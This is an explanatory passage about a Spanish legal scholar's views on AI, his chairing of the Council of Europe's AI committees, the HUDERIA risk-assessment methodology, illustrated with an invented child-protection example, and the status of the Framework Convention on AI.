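In the second chapter, Hernández Ramos writes that general AI is science fiction. By general AI he means a system that could do most of what humans can. He writes that every system now in use is narrow, that general AI has made no progress in fifty years, and that all experts expect it to take a long time, if it ever comes. He thinks AI systems copy behaviour without any inner logic, so he likens them to "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues.

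The statement about experts was wrong when the book appeared, because several of the field's best-known researchers expected such systems within a decade or two. "Narrow" was also a poor description of models that could already translate, write software and summarise case law. He partly concedes this, adding that the rapid advances of the 2020s might make his statements inexact or even false.

He pays more attention to the change in his survey answers. He describes AI agents that carry out tasks for a user, and groups of agents that could read someone's email, arrange their diary and buy train tickets. He even writes that AI could supplant the human being, by which he seems to mean the loss of human freedom and judgement in important decisions. Neither these answers nor the book's opening chapters discuss an AI system that resists its operators, or a catastrophe caused by losing control of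 one.

The book instead treats human control as a legal requirement. It distinguishes systems whose every decision a person reviews, those a person only supervises for errors, and those that act with no human involvement. Hernández Ramos believes constitutional law requires the first kind for many uses. His example in the survey is a conviction for a serious crime. In the book, his main example is lethal autonomous weapons, which he says already exist. The treaty he helped negotiate does not cover national defence, so it does not require a person to review those weapons' decisions.

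In the survey, he says his view that the existing theory of fundamental rights is still adequate also depends on AI remaining narrow. He adds that agents and progress towards general AI could change his answer on new rights.

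## Chair of the Council of Europe's AI committees, September 2024 to December 2026

The CAI held its 11th plenary in Strasbourg from 17 to 19 September 2024, twelve days after the Framework Convention opened for signature in Vilnius. The terms of its chair, vice-chair and seven other bureau members had expired. According to the Council of Europe's report of the meeting, the committee elected Hernández Ramos as chair until its mandate ended on 31 December 2025. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who had chaired the treaty negotiations, became vice-chair.

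The chair runs the plenaries, represents the committee in public, and works with the bureau to prepare what the members will discuss. The new bureau met in Paris on 13 November 2024, where it approved the draft agenda for the next plenary and suggested dates for 2025, according to the Council of Europe's minutes. It also rejected a request for observer status from Réseau Lexing, a network of technology lawyers, without putting it to the full committee. The bureau reasoned that the International Bar Association, already an observer, represented essentially the same interests.

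A bureau can therefore influence which questions reach the members and who attends the meetings, but only the plenary can adopt the committee's texts, and only the Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty.

### How HUDERIA came about

The CAI's main remaining task was HUDERIA, which it had to finish by the end of 2024. Article 16 of the treaty, on risk assessment, does not tell states how to carry one out. In January 2023 the delegates had agreed to deal with this on three levels:

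- the binding general duty in Article 16;
- the HUDERIA Methodology, a non-binding guide to the steps of an assessment;
- the HUDERIA Model, non-binding practical material for people carrying out those steps.

The Council of Europe's staff presented the draft methodology with a team from the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. They had tested it in June and July 2024 with teams from Andorra, Canada, Israel, Japan, Moldova, the Netherlands and Ukraine. Five of the teams brought an AI system that their country was using or developing, and the other two worked on an invented one. Each team had a one-hour introduction, four three-hour online workshops and a feedback session.

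That was enough to find out where engineers and officials got stuck, but not whether the method prevents harm, because nobody followed the systems afterwards to see how they affected people.

At the September plenary the delegations supported the draft but found it hard to use. They wanted a core text of 20 to 25 pages at most, with the rest in appendices, and more consistent technical terms. They also asked for a better explanation of how to grade risks, who in a team does what, and which events should trigger a new assessment. More fundamentally, they wanted teams to face the "zero" question of whether to go ahead with the system at all, since an assessment that skips it can only improve a project, even one that perhaps should not exist.

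Ten weeks later, Hernández Ramos chaired the 12th plenary, where the CAI adopted the Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). At the bureau's suggestion, the committee deferred the Model to 2025.

### One program through the steps

In *Council of Europe Publishes Aid for AI Impact Assessments*, the legal journal eucrim describes the approach as socio-technical, meaning that an assessment covers the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. In an invented example, a town's child-protection service wants a program that ranks reports from schools and doctors by urgency, so that social workers know which family to visit first. The developers trained it on ten years of the town's case files.

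The town's team begins with a context-based risk analysis, or COBRA, in which they examine where the town will use the program, how the developers built it and how the staff will work with it. The setting is sensitive because a wrong ranking can leave a child in danger or send officials into a family's home without good reason. The case files contain far more about poor families, who had more contact with the town's services. Social workers with too many cases may also follow the ranking without thinking.

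The team links these facts to specific rights, such as family life and equality. It also considers the rule of law, since parents cannot contest a ranking they do not know about. If the team had found little risk, it could have chosen lighter measures.

In the next step, stakeholder engagement, the team works out whom the program affects and whose views are missing, then talks to those people. A parents' group explains that one clinic reports every missed appointment and that many of its patients have no car. The program has been treating appointments missed because of bad bus service as a sign of neglect. Engineers who only measured how well the program reproduced past decisions would probably not have noticed this.

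In the impact assessment, the team rates each possible harm. Jordi Ascensi Sala, Andorra's delegate in the CAI, listed the criteria as scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it affects), probability and reversibility (whether anyone can undo it) in a session recorded in EuroDIG's *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2025). An unnecessary visit is fairly likely and upsets many families, but most get over it. A missed case of abuse is rarer but may be impossible to put right, so the version of the program with the fewest errors is not necessarily the safest.

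The team then writes a mitigation plan to remove missed appointments from the data, have a social worker read every report regardless of its rank, and tell parents how to challenge a decision. If the remaining danger is too great, the town should drop the program.

Otherwise the team repeats the assessment from time to time, and whenever something important changes, such as the software or the data source. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* (2024) announcement presents these regular reassessments as a requirement of the method, though using the method is voluntary.

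### What a voluntary method can do

HUDERIA has no legal effect, and the CAI did not intend it as an aid to interpreting the treaty. A state that has ratified the treaty must meet the basic standard in Article 16, but it may use another method or only parts of HUDERIA. A parent could not win a case against the town merely by showing that the town skipped the meeting with the parents' group.

The team also largely judges its own project, so if the mayor has already announced the program, the team may be tempted to rate an awkward risk as unlikely. Access Now warned CAHAI about self-assessment in 2020, and a better questionnaire does not remove that problem.

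The method is more useful to a public body that wants to act responsibly but does not know how. A small town can hardly write its own assessment method, but it can ask a supplier HUDERIA's questions before signing a contract. Ascensi Sala argued that a small municipality in Andorra is not very different from one in Germany, France or Spain, so they could learn from one another's assessments. That works only if the towns that do assessments first share their results.

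In his message as chair on the Council of Europe's CAI page, Hernández Ramos acknowledged that other methods for assessing effects on human rights already existed. He saw HUDERIA's added value in combining the technical and social sides of AI with the Council of Europe's legal standards, above all on democracy and the rule of law. In September 2024, the delegations had asked for the draft to give better guidance on identifying issues of democracy and the rule of law. These can be hard to identify. The town's team can ask parents about unfair visits, but a team assessing a program that selects political news would struggle to find people who could tell it how the program affected public debate.

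The Model has taken longer than planned. The CAI had completed its COBRA materials by 25 February 2026, when the Committee of Ministers dealt with them. The formal decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of the materials, but a Council of Europe news item, also titled *HUDERIA Model* (2026), announced that the ministers had "approved" them.

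The decision is the better guide, because the ministers do not adopt a text by taking note of it. It also matches the CAI's plan, agreed in September 2024, to adopt HUDERIA itself and have the ministers take note, which would keep the work flexible. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Platform II Advances Practical Approaches to AI Risk and Governance* describes a later meeting where participants discussed an online version of the method and a study of what private companies need from it.

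### Speaking for the treaty

Much of the chair's work was promotion. By November 2024 Hernández Ramos had been in contact with non-member states that might join the treaty, had taken part in a symposium in Budapest, and was about to represent the CAI in Geneva and Warsaw. The bureau decided to list members who could stand in for him and Schneider at some events.

On 12 May 2025 he moderated a session on the treaty and HUDERIA at EuroDIG, a yearly European forum on internet policy hosted that year by the Council of Europe. He described AI as an extraordinary opportunity and a serious risk to rights, democracy and the rule of law, and said the main concern was to assess systems before they caused problems. He accepted that many people would find the treaty imperfect, but stressed that it was the first of its kind.

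The panel was franker about the treaty than most official statements are. Jasper Finke, who led the German delegation but spoke for himself, called the negotiations a success under the circumstances. The delegates had about a year and a half, and he explained that negotiators who lack time have to fall back on abstract principles. In his 2024 article, Hernández Ramos had attributed the general wording to differences between the countries' legal systems. Finke mentioned those differences too, but if lack of time also contributed, more time could have made the treaty less vague.

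An audience member asked whether the treaty would have a "Strasbourg effect", similar to the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies and governments elsewhere to adopt EU rules. Finke would not predict one. He thought the effect would depend on whether states, companies and local authorities used the tools they now had.

On 29 May 2025, Hernández Ramos gave a keynote at a University of Trieste conference in Gorizia. According to the Council of Europe's *CAI Chair Participates in University of Trieste Conference on AI* (2025), he said that human values must be "the essence" of how people design, develop and deploy AI, and that the treaty had a key role in this. In 2026 he took part in a hearing on AI and human rights before a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which is made up of members of national parliaments.

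His public remarks are much less critical than his academic work, where he had written that the compromise over private companies lowered the treaty's standards. The difference is what one would expect, since he speaks for a committee of governments and wants more governments to sign.

### From the CAI to CDNET

The CAI held its last plenary from 3 to 5 November 2025, about two months before CDNET replaced it. The Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025) gives the new committee a mandate until 31 December 2027 and tasks it with promoting signatures and ratifications of the treaty until the treaty has a Conference of the Parties. Each member state has one vote on the new committee.

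CDNET held its first meeting in Strasbourg from 15 to 17 April 2026. It elected Hernández Ramos as chair and Schneider again as vice-chair, according to the Council of Europe's *Rapport de réunion* (2026). It also made Hernández Ramos its rapporteur on gender equality for two years, responsible for ensuring that the committee takes equality between women and men into account.

The new name covers all "new and emerging digital technologies", and the members discussed whether to deal with anything besides AI. They left the question open, but showed interest in quantum technology, neurotechnology, robotics, AI companions and online hate speech. The mandate leaves limited room for these, since seven of the eleven tasks that the ministers set for 2026 and 2027 are about HUDERIA. The main products, and how far the committee had got with them by spring 2026, were:

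| Product | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Model, part 1: risk analysis and stakeholder engagement | 31 December 2026 | COBRA materials complete; engagement text under revision |
| Model, part 2: roles and responsibilities in an AI project | 31 December 2026 | Chair and staff to prepare a draft |
| Study of trends in AI use | 30 June 2027 | Working group first met on 12 May 2026 |
| Model, part 3: guidelines for buying AI systems | 31 December 2027 | Working group created |
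| Model, part 4: how HUDERIA fits with other standards | 31 December 2027 | Working group created |
| Model, part 5: templates for the paperwork | 31 December 2027 | Postponed until other parts are further along |
| Strategic report on emerging technologies | 31 December 2027 | To follow the study of trends |

The guidelines for buying AI systems may matter most to the town with the child-protection program. Towns usually buy such software from a company, and they can demand information about the training data much more easily before signing the contract than afterwards. Under this timetable, the town may have to wait until the end of 2027 for the guidelines.

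A dispute at the April meeting showed the limits of what a chair can settle alone. Turkey objected to observer status for the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and on 16 April the committee closed the matter in line with the objection. The Netherlands had it reopened the next day. The members could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, so they postponed the decision to a written vote in June. Meanwhile, they admitted 34 other organisations, including Homo Digitalis, which had helped write the 2020 feasibility study.

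CDNET scheduled its second plenary for 21 to 23 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Meetings of the CDNET* page. In April the members had asked for a full text on roles and responsibilities to adopt at that meeting, ten weeks before the deadline.

### An advisory seat in Spain

In the same month as his election at CDNET, Hernández Ramos also joined the advisory committee of the "ideas laboratory" run by AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI. The committee's members come from universities, business, public bodies and civil society, and AESIA's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA* (2026) lists him among nine academics. According to AESIA's *The Laboratory*, the committee was due to start work on 9 April 2026, with disinformation and "women and AI" as its first two subjects. Its members identify problems, and working groups then develop public policy recommendations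 to address them.

The advisory committee's other members include AESIA's director, Alberto Gago Fernández, who sat for Spain in the CAHAI working group of September 2020, and Lorenzo Cotino Hueso, who represents Spain's data protection agency. Cotino Hueso had doubted that AESIA was independent enough, and his doubt has some support, since AESIA's president is also the government's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The committee has no part in enforcing the EU AI Act, so Hernández Ramos can advise on policy as a member but has no power over companies or public offices.

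### The treaty's status

The treaty had ten signatories when Hernández Ramos became chair and 21 after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The new signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Uruguay, the only Latin American country among them. No African state has signed. His contribution to this increase is hard to measure, because governments decide whether to sign and several of the new signatories had helped negotiate the text.

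Ratification has gone much more slowly. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record of the treaty's status, listed only one ratification in late October 2026, by the EU on 15 May at a Committee of Ministers meeting in Chișinău. The treaty enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, so it could not have been in force in December 2026 even if four more states had ratified straight away.

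Entry into force is harder than it looks because three of the five ratifications must come from Council of Europe members. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member, and Finke explained at EuroDIG that its 27 states will not ratify separately. The three must therefore come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not, although Turkey has a seat on CDNET's bureau.

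Three parties have already declared how they will treat private companies, the issue that nearly caused the negotiations to fail. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will do so through the AI Act, much as Hernández Ramos expected when he argued that the two texts complement each other. Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures", which critics had objected to.

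Moldova's representative told CDNET in April 2026 that the country was working to speed up ratification. Until Moldova ratifies the treaty and it enters into force, a Moldovan who loses a housing benefit because of a faulty program cannot rely on the treaty, even against a public office.
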